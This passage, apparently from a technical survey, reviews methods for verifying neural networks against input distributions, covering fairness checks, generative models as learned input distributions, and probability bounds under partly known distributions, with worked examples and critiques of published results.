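In one test, on a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, 2,850 samples gave positive rates of 84.8% for women and 88.0% for men. Sun and colleagues state that each estimate is accurate to half a percentage point with 95% confidence, but the sample is too small for that. With roughly 1,425 people of each sex, the standard error is already about 0.9 points, and their own formula would require around 50,000 people of each sex. Their verdict of "fair" is still probably correct for the distribution they used, because the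 3.1-point difference is far below the 10-point limit.

That distribution is a bigger concern. By default, the method draws each input uniformly from its range, which produces unrealistic people. The network predicts a high income for over 80% of them, but only about a quarter of the people in the census dataset have one.

A chain that contains only groups and decisions records the acceptance rates, so it gives no more information than ordinary sampling. Adding states for other inputs or hidden units helps locate the source of a difference. Sun and colleagues adjusted the ten most influential units in a credit-scoring network whose results differed by 16.8 points between age groups. This reduced the difference to 11.3 points, still above the limit, and lowered accuracy from 100% to 94.5%.

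They also compared three tools in six tests. Each test checked one of three six-layer networks for one protected attribute, such as age or sex. FairSquare timed out at 15 minutes in all six. VeriFair took 2 to 245 seconds, and the Markov-chain method took less than a second each time. Both returned "fair" in every test, including the one for age on the credit network, which had failed before. For this comparison, however, Sun and colleagues merged the ages into two groups and set a tolerance of 0.15. Merging groups can hide large differences between them, so a fairness verdict also depends on how the groups are drawn.

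### Adding up polytopes

Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, start from the exact shape of the network's decisions. They use star sets to compute the acceptance region for each group, which is a list of polytopes, and define three measures:

- The volumetric symmetric difference is the volume of the inputs that the network accepts for one group and rejects for the other. It needs no population model.
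- The weighted symmetric difference weights these inputs by how common they are.
- Net preference applies the same acceptance region to both groups and compares the resulting acceptance probabilities.

The two symmetric differences detect unequal treatment of people who are otherwise alike. Net preference detects a disadvantage that arises from attributes correlated with the group. For the hiring network, both symmetric differences are zero, because the network ignores ethnicity, but the net preference is 9.6 percentage points. (This follows the description of net preference in the paper. The printed formula uses each group's own acceptance region instead.)

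Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues recommend using the unweighted volume instead when the input distribution is unknown. In their experiments, the model with the smallest weighted difference also had the smallest volume in 11 of 16 trials. They compared four ways of training a model, so chance alone would give about 4 matches. The volume is therefore informative, but choosing by volume would have given a different model in the other 5 trials.

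Measuring the polytopes is the bottleneck. Integrating a density over them directly was too slow with more than two dimensions, so the method places a grid over the inputs. It computes the volume of each polytope's overlap with each grid cell and multiplies this by the density there. With 11 continuous inputs and ten intervals per input, the grid has 10¹¹ cells. The work also grows exponentially with the number of categorical inputs, because the method analyses every combination of categories separately.

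The grid also makes the results approximate, since the density varies within each cell. As with probabilistic stars, the regions are exact and only their probabilities are approximate.

### Counting the people treated fairly

A counterexample to individual fairness proves that the network would treat somebody unfairly, but it doesn't show how many people are affected. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) measures how much of the input domain is treated fairly or unfairly. The tool divides the domain into boxes and, in each box, bounds the network's output for each of the protected attribute's two values. If both ranges lie on the same side of zero, the network treats everyone in the box fairly. If they lie on opposite sides, it treats everyone there unfairly. Otherwise the tool splits the box, up to a fixed number of times. It reports the shares of the domain that are certified as fair,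 falsified (proved unfair) and undecided.

Their illustrative network decides whom to hire from an interview score s between 1 and 5, years of experience y between 0 and 5, and sex g, which is 0 for women and 1 for men. It hires the applicant if

0.2 ReLU(2s + 0.5g + 1.2y) − ReLU(−0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4y)

is positive. There are 30 combinations of score and experience. The first split certifies all 12 combinations with a score of 4 or 5, and the next certifies the six with a score of 3. Checking the other 12 by hand shows that six are fair and six are not, so the network treats 80% of the combinations fairly. (One of the unfair cases is a tie: a man with a score of 1 and no experience gets exactly zero, which counts as a rejection.)

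Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks trained on four datasets. The table shows the range of results for each dataset.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Networks | Certified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 84% to 96% | 0% | 4% to 16% |
| German credit, age | 5 | 33% to 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% to 67% |
| Adult income, sex | 12 | 19% to 91% | 0% | 9% to 81% |
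| Compas reoffending, race | 7 | 97% to 98% | 2% to 3% | 0% |

The analysis took at most about eight minutes. Fairify certified less than 1% of the domain on 22 of the 32 networks within roughly half an hour per network.

FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks, including more than 71,000 in one, so a zero in the "falsified" column does not mean that a network is fair. The zeros occur because, once a box is small enough, the tool stops splitting it as soon as a random check finds a counterexample, and counts the whole box as undecided.

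FairQuant settled every case for the Compas networks, the largest of which has 10,000 hidden units. However, the reported figures fit a domain of only 625 combinations of the other attributes. For example, one network has 15 counterexamples, which make up 2.40% of the domain. If the domain is that small, running each network on 1,250 inputs would give the same answer without any verification.

All these percentages treat every combination of attributes as equally likely. The domain for the German credit networks contains over 435 trillion individuals, far more than have ever lived, so a certified share of 58% could correspond to almost any share of real applicants. Kim and colleagues say their method extends easily to other distributions. Changing the distribution can change the share a lot. In the small hiring network, it would rise from 80% to 100% if nobody with an interview score below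 3 applied.

The Verified Fairness score in NNV3, the tool from Tumlin and colleagues, is the share of individual test inputs for which the tool proves fairness. Starting from these inputs avoids implausible combinations. For two networks trained on the Adult data, the score was 89% and 87% when only the sensitive attribute could change. It fell to 69% and 71% when the other attributes could also vary by up to 0.05, and to 22% and 27% when they could vary by up to 0.10. Wider variation makes a person's neighbourhood more likely to cross the decision boundary. It also slows the proof, and for the second network the average time per person rose from 0.7 to 99 seconds.

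Verified Fairness describes a population only if the tested people are a random sample from it, and even then the score is subject to sampling error. A low score doesn't prove that the network is unfair, because the tool may have failed to find a proof.

Neither FairQuant nor Verified Fairness measures group fairness. A network that rejects everyone would count as 100% fair on both. So would a network that ignores the protected attribute but relies on a close substitute for it, as long as the other inputs stay fixed. Tumlin and colleagues plan to add group fairness to NNV3.

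### One network, two population models

The hiring network fails demographic parity because one line in the population model adds 5 to the college rank of protected applicants. Without this line, college rank and experience have the same distribution in both groups, so the ratio rises from 0.48 to exactly 1 and the same network passes.

| Difference in mean college rank | Hired, protected group | Hired, others | Ratio | Verdict at γ = 0.8 |
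|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 places | 9.0% | 18.6% | 0.48 | fails |
| 0 places | 18.6% | 18.6% | 1 | passes |

The verdict changes when the difference is about 1.7 places. This is small compared with the standard deviation of 10 places within each group, so a modest error in the population model could reverse the verdict. The ratio also depends on other parts of the model. If protected applicants had a college rank 5 places worse but also 5 more years of experience, the ratio would again be almost exactly 1.

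Albarghouthi and colleagues imagine a government agency publishing an official population model, based for instance on census data. Organisations would have to use this model to measure the fairness of their decision programs, so a company could not choose a model that makes its network look fair. But the people who apply to a particular employer can differ from the general population, so a network that passes the fairness test under the official model may still fail it on the employer's actual applicants.

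## Input distributions learned from data

The population model in the hiring example can be written by hand because it draws only three numbers per applicant, but nobody can write a formula for the photographs that a car's camera will record. Researchers instead train a generative model on example images. This second neural network turns simple random numbers, called latent variables, into realistic inputs, and a verifier can use it as the input distribution.

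### Why most images in a pixel box are noise

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the set of all possible images is a box in 784 dimensions. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black background, so suppose an image needs at least 500 pixels below 10% brightness to look like a digit. If every pixel is independently and uniformly distributed, the probability of this is below 10⁻²⁹⁰. Nearly all images in the box look like television static. The probability of a violation under the uniform distribution therefore measures how the network handles static, and it could be the same for a network that classifies every digit correctly and one that classifies every digit incorrectly.

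Counterexamples from the box tend to be noise too. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) searched all 10 × 10 pixel greyscale images for ones that a digit classifier labels as a 7 or an 8 with low confidence. The images the verifier found contained no recognisable digit. An engineer learns little from them, because low confidence is a sensible response to noise.

A small box around one real photograph avoids this problem, but it covers only slight changes to each pixel, not larger changes such as a shadow or a skid mark on a runway.

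### Three kinds of generative model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a few latent variables, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from them. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and pushes the latent variables towards a standard Gaussian distribution. After training, the decoder can generate new images from latent variables drawn from that Gaussian.

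A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a discriminator trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A conditional GAN also gives the generator a label, such as the camera's position.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network F that turns latent variables z into an input x. Because one can run it backwards, it also provides the density of any given input:

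p(x) = p_Z(F⁻¹(x)) · |det ∂F⁻¹/∂x|,

where p_Z is the density of the latent variables and the determinant measures how much F⁻¹ stretches or compresses volume near x.

| Model | Samples | Density of a given input | Number of latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | yes | only an estimate | usually few |
| GAN | yes | none | usually few |
| Normalizing flow | yes | exact formula | same as the number of inputs |

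In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues describe a common trade-off between GANs and VAEs. GANs generally produce sharper images than VAEs but cover less of the variety in real images. For a safety guarantee, leaving out real images is usually worse than producing blurry ones, because the analysis cannot reveal violations among the missing images.

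### Joining the generator to the network

Let G be the generator and f the network under test. Feeding the output of G into f gives a single joined network, f(G(z)), whose inputs are the latent variables. The learned distribution is by definition the distribution of G(z), so

P(f(x) ≤ 0 for a generated input x) = P(f(G(z)) ≤ 0).

The right-hand side is a violation probability under a simple distribution, usually of independent Gaussian or uniform variables. Methods for such distributions therefore apply to the joined network if they can handle its size and activation functions. As in the hiring example, correlated inputs are no longer a difficulty, because the latent variables are independent even though the neighbouring pixels they produce are strongly correlated.

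For the running example, suppose a generator with one standard Gaussian latent variable z produces

x1 = z/2 and x2 = |z|/2.

A ReLU network can compute this, since x1 = ReLU(z/2) − ReLU(−z/2) and x2 is the sum of the same two terms. The generated inputs form a V in the square, with its point at (0, 0) and its arms ending near (−2, 2) and (2, 2). On the right arm f is 1.5 − z, so violations begin at z = 1.5. On the left arm f is 1.5 − |z|/2, so they begin at z = −3. The violation probability is

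P(z ≥ 1.5) + P(z ≤ −3) = 6.68% + 0.13% ≈ 6.8%.

An ordinary verifier might return (2, −2) as a counterexample to the original property. The joined network rules it out, because no value of z produces it.

The calculation proves that an input drawn from this generator violates the property with probability 6.8%. It would prove the same about real inputs only if they had the same distribution as the generator's output. Further verification cannot show that they do, because the verifier never receives a real input.

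Joining the networks also gives the verifier more to analyse. In the running example, it raises the number of ReLUs from two to four and loosens the bounds. For z between −4 and 4, each of the generator's ReLUs outputs between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic adds these ranges, which gives 0 to 4 for x2. The true range is 0 to 2 because the two ReLUs are never positive together, which interval arithmetic doesn't take into account. The wider range gives a lower bound on f of −4.5, compared with a true minimum of −2.5.

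### Latent boxes and their probability

Toledo and colleagues published DFV in 2021 and describe it as the first method to use generative models to verify neural networks. DFV places a VAE's decoder in front of the network, and an existing tool searches the latent box in which every variable lies between −c and c. They tested it with seven tools, 93 generative models and two networks, one that recognises clothing and one that steers a drone. The counterexamples resembled the training data much more closely than those from ordinary searches, both visually and by standard measures of similarity.

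If the tool proves that the property holds throughout the latent box, the violation probability under the learned distribution is at most the probability outside the box. Toledo and colleagues write that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure, like PROVEN's three-sigma rule, applies to a single variable. With 32 latent variables, the box contains 99.998% of the distribution, so the error is harmless here. With c = 1, the box would contain only 0.0005%, so a verifier that can only handle c = 1 would prove almost nothing about the distribution as a whole.

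A model with few latent variables suits methods that split the input space, such as branch-and-bound on boxes. A flow has as many latent variables as the image has pixels, so splitting them is no easier than splitting the pixels.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a joined network to verify a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on a runway. The controller receives an 8 × 16 pixel image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A fixed formula converts these estimates into a steering angle.

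Katz and colleagues trained a conditional GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent variables for everything else that affects the view, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Each latent variable is uniform between −1 and 1. The joined network has four inputs instead of 128, and two of them, position and heading, appear in the safety requirements. Most verifiers cannot analyse the GAN's convolutional generator, so they trained a plain ReLU network with four layers of 256 units to imitate it.

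The verification has three steps:

1. It divides the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell it computes the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can produce, over every state in the cell and every value of the latent variables.
3. It uses these ranges and the equations of motion to find all the cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeats this over time.

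If the aircraft starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it never leaves the runway. From any starting position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. This is a worst-case guarantee over the latent variables, so it holds for every sequence of images the generator can produce from the permitted latent values.

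However, Katz and colleagues let each latent variable range only from −0.8 to 0.8, because the generator often produced images with visible flaws near the edge of the latent space. This smaller square holds 64% of the probability under the original uniform distribution, so the guarantee leaves out 36% of the images that the generator was trained to produce for each state. It is reasonable to treat the smaller square as a new input distribution, because the restriction did little harm to the generator's coverage of the training images. But then the people verifying the controller have also changed the distribution after looking at the first results.

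They measured that coverage by using a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image that the generator can produce. The generator's recall is the share of training images whose closest match is within a chosen distance. The measure detected mode collapse, a known failure in which a GAN produces only part of the variety in the real data. One version of the small generator, trained directly against the discriminator, produced only views from between the centreline dashes, and its recall was clearly worse.

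High recall doesn't show that the controller is safe on real images, though. The distance between a real image and its nearest generated one is rarely zero, and a controller could in principle respond differently to the two. Katz and colleagues compared the controller's estimates on real and generated images and found similar errors. They also simulated nine starting positions with both kinds of image, and the aircraft followed similar paths. These results support the generator for the 200-metre stretch of runway that supplied the training images, but the tests didn't cover other weather or times of day, which Katz and colleagues left to future work.

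### Later uses of joined networks

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes the joined GAN and controller as the state of the art for verifying control from images. It explains that the approach is attractive because there is no established mathematical description of the images a system might encounter.

The 2026 verification competition includes a similar problem. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, a generator produces an image of a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a discriminator estimates the distance from the image. A verification tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The requested distance and the latent variables may vary only within small ranges, so each proof covers a small part of the learned distribution.

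Early work on joined networks assumed that both networks are piecewise linear. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents a method that also handles smooth activation functions such as sigmoids, which many generators use. Earlier tools bounded each sigmoid only once and stopped without an answer if the bounds were too loose. The new method can tighten the bounds and repeat the analysis.

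Diffusion models are harder to verify because they generate an output by running a network repeatedly, starting from noise, and each repetition adds layers to the joined network. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) verifies regions of the latent space of models that generate paths for a robot or vehicle. Including diffusion models required shorter paths, few diffusion steps and a sampler that is random only at the start. Verification still took considerably longer than for GANs, and acceptable regions were harder to find.

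### Probability bounds along a line

The methods above mostly check whether a latent region contains a violation. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) instead bounds the probability of a violation when latent variables are distributed uniformly along a line segment. Moving along such a segment often changes the generated image gradually. For example, images generated along the segment between the encodings of a photograph and its mirror image can show a head turning from one side to the other.

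ApproxLine carries the segment through the joined network layer by layer. It cuts the segment wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so every piece stays straight. Each piece keeps a weight equal to its share of the original segment. This is exact, but a generator can bend the segment into an enormous number of pieces. ApproxLine therefore replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes that contain them, and gives each box the total weight of its pieces. This preserves how much probability each box holds but not where in the box the probability lies.

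At the output, a box adds its whole weight to the lower bound if every point in it has the required result, and to the upper bound if at least one point could have it. The remaining straight pieces contribute exactly the fraction of their length that has this result.

In the running example, let z be uniform between −4 and 4. The generator maps this interval onto the two arms of the V, each with probability one half. A quarter of the left arm and five eighths of the right arm violate the property, so the exact violation probability is 43.75%. Replacing the whole right arm with the box [0, 2] × [0, 2] would leave half the probability undecided and give bounds of 12.5% and 62.5%. Replacing only the part where z is above 3 with its own box would not loosen the bounds, because every point in that box violates the property.

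Ordinary linear bounds fail on such problems because they describe convex sets. A convex set that contains two images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. For a face and its mirror image, that average is a meaningless blend. In the running example, the average of the two ends of the V is (0, 2), which violates the property even though the generator never produces it.

Mirman and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities. The joined network had nearly 100,000 units, three quarters of them in the decoder, and the second network detected 40 attributes such as "bald" or "young". For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, they tried to bound the average probability that an image between the two keeps those attributes. ApproxLine's lower and upper bounds differed by less than 0.2 percentage points on average and took under 30 seconds to compute, while exact analysis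 often ran out of memory.

Sampling did much worse in this comparison, but the test was not quite fair. The researchers required sampling to produce a range 0.2 percentage points wide at 99.99% confidence within 60 seconds, and recorded a range of 0% to 100% when it ran out of time. At the same confidence, 10,000 images would give a range at most about 4 points wide.

Other experiments used single photographs. For one face and its mirror image, the researchers compared four generative models and proved that, in the worst case, 32 of the 40 attributes stayed constant along the whole segment. When they added a moustache to another face, 30 attributes stayed constant, and the detector's output for "no beard" stayed the same for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment.

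These probabilities cover positions on one line, not faces in general. A single line has probability zero under the full latent distribution, and points near its middle can be unusual. If two encodings are independent draws from a standard 32-dimensional Gaussian, their midpoint is typically about 4 units from the origin, and less than 1% of draws fall that close. Even on a line through the typical region, a uniform distribution can give very different results from a Gaussian one, as in the running example, where the probability changes from 6.8% to 43.75%.

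The published version of this work, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), calls the verifier GenProve. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also treats changes to an image's content as directions in latent space, but it certifies that the network's prediction stays the same, rather than bounding a probability.

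### VeriFlow and its typical inputs

Abu Zaid and colleagues designed the flow model VeriFlow so that a verifier can search only the densest part of a learned distribution and the probability of that part is known. The design depends on the flow's layers and the distribution of its latent variables.

The main type of layer is additive coupling. It divides the variables into two groups, a and b, and computes

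a′ = a and b′ = b + m(a),

where m is a ReLU network. To invert the layer, one subtracts m(a) from b′, which is possible because a is still available. The network m doesn't have to be invertible itself. The whole layer is piecewise affine, so verifiers for ReLU networks can analyse it.

The layer shifts points without changing volumes. For instance, if m(a) = ReLU(a), the point (1, 1) moves to (1, 2), and every other point with a = 1 moves up by the same amount. The flow also contains invertible linear maps and rescaling, which change all volumes by the same factor. The determinant in the density formula is therefore constant, and an input's density is a fixed multiple of the density of its latent point, so the densest inputs come from the densest latent points.

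For the latent variables, VeriFlow uses a distribution whose density depends only on the L1 distance from the origin,

|z1| + |z2| + … + |zd|,

and falls as this distance grows. One example is the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to the exponential of minus the L1 distance. All latent points with a density above some threshold then form the set where the L1 distance is below some radius r. In two dimensions this is a diamond. Its sides are flat, so linear constraints describe it exactly, whereas the corresponding set for a Gaussian is a round ball. Choosing r is easy too. For a set that holds a probability q, r is the value that the L1 distance stays below with probability q.

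Suppose the inputs in the running example come from the simplest possible flow, x = z/4, with two independent Laplace variables and no truncation. The L1 distance of z stays below r with probability

1 − (1 + r)e⁻ʳ.

For r = 6, this probability is 98.3%. The corresponding inputs form the diamond |x1| + |x2| < 1.5, in which the property always holds. A verifier that proves this also proves that the violation probability is at most 1.7%. The true value is 0.56%, because some inputs outside the diamond also satisfy the property. Abu Zaid and colleagues report only whether the property holds on the chosen set, and don't derive a bound on the violation probability.

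### What the VeriFlow experiments found

The experiments used MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, with a separate flow for each digit. The classifiers were about 90% accurate. Within the densest 1% of the learned distribution, the verifier again found images that the classifier labelled as a 7 or an 8 with low confidence, but this time they looked like those digits. When Abu Zaid and colleagues searched the tail of the distribution for images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, they found oddly shaped but recognisable digits.

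Another experiment measured how long it takes to complete a proof that the classifier labels every image in a region as a zero. The time grew linearly with the depth of the classifier, up to 15 layers, and each proof took only seconds. Larger regions were much harder for Marabou, an exact solver, which reached its 200-second limit on a region that ERAN, an approximate tool, handled in 20 milliseconds.

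These proofs cover only part of the densest 1%, because ERAN could not represent the whole diamond-shaped set. Even a proof for the full set would only show that the violation probability is at most 99%. A useful bound would require a proof on a set that holds nearly all the probability, and the experiments don't show that such a proof is feasible.

The set's shape causes a further problem, which Abu Zaid and colleagues discuss. Solvers tend to return counterexamples from its corners, and these often look unrealistic. With 100 Laplace variables, the densest 1% has a radius of about 78, so a corner has one variable at 78 and all the others at zero. In a typical draw, the largest variable is only about 5. The flow was never trained to produce realistic images from points like that corner, even though the corner has a higher density than 99% of draws.

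The researchers reduced this problem by using a different latent distribution, in which the logarithm of the L1 distance is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The radius for the densest 1% is then about 0.85, which puts the corners at about 6 times the largest variable in a typical draw, instead of 15 times. Images sampled from the corners improved, but the corners are still unusual. The researchers conclude that setting these density levels properly remains an open problem.

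The unusual latent distributions didn't make the model fit worse overall. On full-size MNIST, both fitted the test images better than a Gaussian, and the second fitted best. Results were mixed on three artificial two-dimensional datasets, and the Gaussian fitted best on one.

### Rejecting unrealistic tests

A generative model can also filter out improbable test inputs. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used a variational autoencoder (VAE) to check test images generated by three tools, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. They ran the tools on eight neural networks that classify handwritten digits or house numbers. The VAE estimated how probable each image was, and they treated images with estimates below a threshold as invalid.

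On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, but the rate depended heavily on the tool. Every test from DeepConcolic was invalid, while DeepXplore's rate on the digit classifiers ranged from under 1% to over 90%, depending on how it altered the images. Invalid tests can also make a test set look more thorough than it is. In one case, 100 valid tests activated 69% of a network's units, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 81%.

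The 42% figure depends on the VAE. Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a model that gives explicit densities, and it rejected all of DLFuzz's tests for the digit classifiers. The VAE had rejected 36% to 46% of them for three classifiers and less than 1% for the fourth. The researchers had chosen each model's threshold to separate digits from pictures of clothing, which both models did with error rates below 2%. But a slightly altered digit is much harder to judge than a shirt, and the disagreement over DLFuzz's tests suggests that low error rates on clothing don't imply low error rates on altered digits. The study gives good evidence that many generated tests are unrealistic, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many.

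Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's search to look for errors on probable images. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. They used the same VAE to determine which tests were valid, so part of this gain could come from unrealistic images that the VAE scores as probable.

### When foreign data get a higher density

A density model can even assign higher densities to a different kind of data than to the kind it was trained on. Dola and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, can do this with images of house numbers. They chose datasets for which this problem was not known to occur.

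A region of high density can have low probability, especially in many dimensions. The density of a standard Gaussian with 100 variables is highest at the origin, where it is about 5 × 10²¹ times higher than at a typical draw, but draws almost never land near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. An image that a flow maps to the origin would therefore score far better than real training images, even if it looked nothing like them.

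This is a serious problem for any method that keeps all inputs above a density threshold, including VeriFlow's typical sets. The verifier looks for any violation in the set, so foreign images can supply counterexamples or prevent a proof however improbable they are. A violation probability is less sensitive to this because it weights a region by its total probability, not its peak density. If the foreign images together have a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the model, they can change the violation probability by at most 10⁻⁹.

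### Missing inputs and impossible ones

Suppose that 2% of the real inputs in the running example lie close to (2, −2), where the property fails, and the rest follow the V. If the generator missed this small group, the computed violation probability would still be 6.8%, but the true probability would be 8.7%. The error is modest here because violations are already common. If the joined network had a violation probability of 10⁻⁷ and the generator omitted one real input in a thousand, violations among the omitted inputs could make the true probability 10,000 times higher. A generator also has the fewest examples to learn from when inputs are rare.

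The opposite error, including impossible inputs that violate the property, makes a network look worse than it is. If no real input has x1 below −1.5, all the violations on the left arm of the V are impossible, and the true probability is slightly below 6.7% instead of 6.8%. A person can often recognise an impossible image by looking at it, so one could correct the probability by taking a random sample of the violating images and estimating what share of them a camera might plausibly record. This can't reveal real inputs that the generator never produces.

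A generator with few latent variables can also reproduce almost no real image exactly. The taxiing generator has four inputs, so its images lie on a four-dimensional surface in a space of 128 pixels, and even slight sensor noise moves an image off that surface. Adding independent noise to each generated pixel would make the model more realistic, but it would increase the joined network's inputs to 132. Katz and colleagues list combining generated variation with noise as future work.

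Training on more images can reduce all these errors if the images represent actual use, but a finite set of images can't show that the learned distribution is exactly right. A guarantee about real inputs therefore also needs a limit on how far the true distribution can be from the learned one.

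## Guarantees when the distribution is only partly known

An ambiguity set is a set of distributions, any of which might be the true one. A guarantee for the whole set limits the largest violation probability among its members:

P(violation) ≤ δ for every distribution P in the set.

If the ambiguity set contains a single distribution, the requirement is the same one that the earlier methods check. If it contains every distribution on the region, the largest violation probability is 1 if any input violates the property, because the true distribution could put all its probability on that input. The guarantee then amounts to ordinary verification. Most useful ambiguity sets lie between these extremes, and the less an engineer knows about the inputs, the larger the set has to be.

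### A range for each parameter

Suppose the inputs of the running example are independent Gaussians, but an engineer knows only that their common mean is between 0 and 0.1 and their common standard deviation is between 0.4 and 0.6. The violation probability is then between 0.4% and about 7%.

Larger inputs never undo a violation here, so the violation probability is greatest at the highest mean. The safe region is convex and contains the mean, so the probability is also greatest at the highest standard deviation. With other networks, the worst parameters can lie between the ends of their ranges, so checking only the ends is not enough.

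Goubault and Putot handle such ranges with probability boxes, or p-boxes. A p-box is the set of all distributions whose cumulative distribution functions lie between two given ones. For example, if an input is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 and a mean between 0 and 0.1, the probability that it is at most 0.4 lies between 72.6% and 78.8%. The p-box also contains non-Gaussian distributions, so a guarantee for it covers more than the original ambiguity set and may be looser.

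### Probability masses on intervals

To compute with a p-box, Goubault and Putot replace it with a Dempster–Shafer structure, which attaches probability masses to intervals instead of points. The mass of an interval can be distributed within it in any way. For any set S, such a structure gives the bounds

total mass of the intervals inside S ≤ P(S) ≤ total mass of the intervals that overlap S.

Suppose each input of the running example lies in [−1, 0.4] with probability 0.90, in [0.4, 1] with probability 0.08 and in [1, 2] with probability 0.02. If the inputs are independent, the probability of each pair of intervals is the product of the two intervals' probabilities.

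| Intervals of the two inputs | Total mass | Range of f | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| both [−1, 0.4] | 0.8100 | 0.7 to 1.5 | safe |
| [−1, 0.4] and [0.4, 1], in either order | 0.1440 | 0.1 to 1.1 | safe |
| [−1, 0.4] and [1, 2], in either order | 0.0360 | −0.9 to 0.5 | undecided |
| both [0.4, 1] | 0.0064 | −0.5 to 0.7 | undecided |
| [0.4, 1] and [1, 2], in either order | 0.0032 | −1.5 to 0.1 | undecided |
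| both [1, 2] | 0.0004 | −2.5 to −0.5 | violating |

The violating pair gives a lower bound of 0.0004 on the violation probability, and adding the undecided pairs gives an upper bound of 0.0460.

Only more information about the inputs can narrow this range. Splitting an undecided box, which would narrow it in branch-and-bound, does not help here because nothing is known about how the mass is divided between the two halves. Both ends of the range are possible. If the mass of [0.4, 1] sits at 1 and the mass of [1, 2] sits at 2, every undecided pair violates the property. If the two masses sit at 0.4 and 1, none does.

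The assumption of independence matters as well.

| Relationship between the inputs | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| independent | 0.04% to 4.6% |
| always in the same interval | 2% to 10% |
| unknown | 0% to 12% |

The 12% arises if 8% of the inputs have both values in [0.4, 1], and another 4% have one value in [1, 2] and the other in [−1, 0.4].

### Passing the masses through a network

The simplest way to analyse a network with Dempster–Shafer structures is to compute one structure for each unit, but this discards information about how units depend on each other. For instance, if one input lies in [−2, 2] and another in [−1, 1], their sum and difference each range from −3 to 3, but they cannot both be 3.

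Goubault and Putot's main method instead builds one box for every combination of input intervals and passes each box through the network as a zonotope. A zonotope is a star set whose variables are limited only by each lying between −1 and 1. Affine layers are therefore exact. If a preactivation x ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the method replaces its ReLU with

λx + (λ|l|/2)(1 + ε), where λ = u/(u − l)

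and ε is a new variable between −1 and 1. This is a band between two parallel lines. Unlike a ProbStar, a Dempster–Shafer structure can use this shortcut, because it only requires that the mass lies somewhere in the zonotope.

The masses of the output zonotopes give lower and upper bounds in the same way as the masses of intervals. The zonotopes never split, so their number stays the same throughout the network.

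One test bounded an output probability of a toy network with two uniformly distributed inputs. The true probability was 25%. With 1,000 intervals per input, separate structures for each unit gave a range of 6.2% to 50.2%, while zonotopes gave 25% to 25.1%. Computing times were similar, at 2.4 and 3 seconds.

### Comparison with ProbStars

Goubault and Putot also ran their method on the ProbStar benchmarks with the same Gaussian inputs. The table compares their results with those of ProbStar at its 10⁻⁵ threshold.

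| Property and network | Zonotopes | Time | ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 2, network 1-6 | 0% to 2.0% | 46 s | 0.0003% to 5.3% | 207 s |
| ACAS Xu 2, network 2-9 | 0% to 7.7% | 51 s | 0.03% to 10.7% | 505 s |
| ACAS Xu 2, network 3-1 | 1.7% to 8.8% | 44 s | 3.1% to 7.3% | 203 s |
| ACAS Xu 2, network 3-7 | 0.006% to 13.6% | 44 s | 0.2% to 7.5% | 331 s |
| ACAS Xu 3, network 1-7 | 100% | 0.25 s | 98.01% to 98.04% | 4.7 s |
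| Rocket 1, network 0 | 0% to 3.4% | 78 s | 4 × 10⁻⁹ to 6.7% | 1,159 s |
| Rocket 2, network 1 | 0% to 0.06% | 69 s | 0% to 1.6% | 449 s |

On the nine networks tested for ACAS Xu property 2, the zonotope method was 3.5 to 10 times faster than ProbStar, but its range was narrower on only three. On the rocket lander, its range was narrower in all four cases. The ProbStar times were measured on its authors' somewhat faster computer, so the real difference in speed is larger. The zonotope bounds are also guaranteed, unlike ProbStar's.

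These tests provide little information about the effect of ambiguity, however, because the input distribution was a fully specified Gaussian. The width of the zonotope ranges comes from dividing that Gaussian into intervals and from approximating the ReLUs. A real ambiguity set would widen the ranges further.

The number of zonotopes also limits the method to a few inputs. For ACAS Xu property 2, Goubault and Putot divided the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which gives 600,000 combinations. They chose these numbers by hand. A simple automatic procedure, which refined the inputs that mattered most, took 112 seconds on network 1-6 and gave a range of 0% to 2.8%.

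In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) acknowledge that the earlier approach is too conservative and use a sampling-based method instead.

### Inputs with a known dependence

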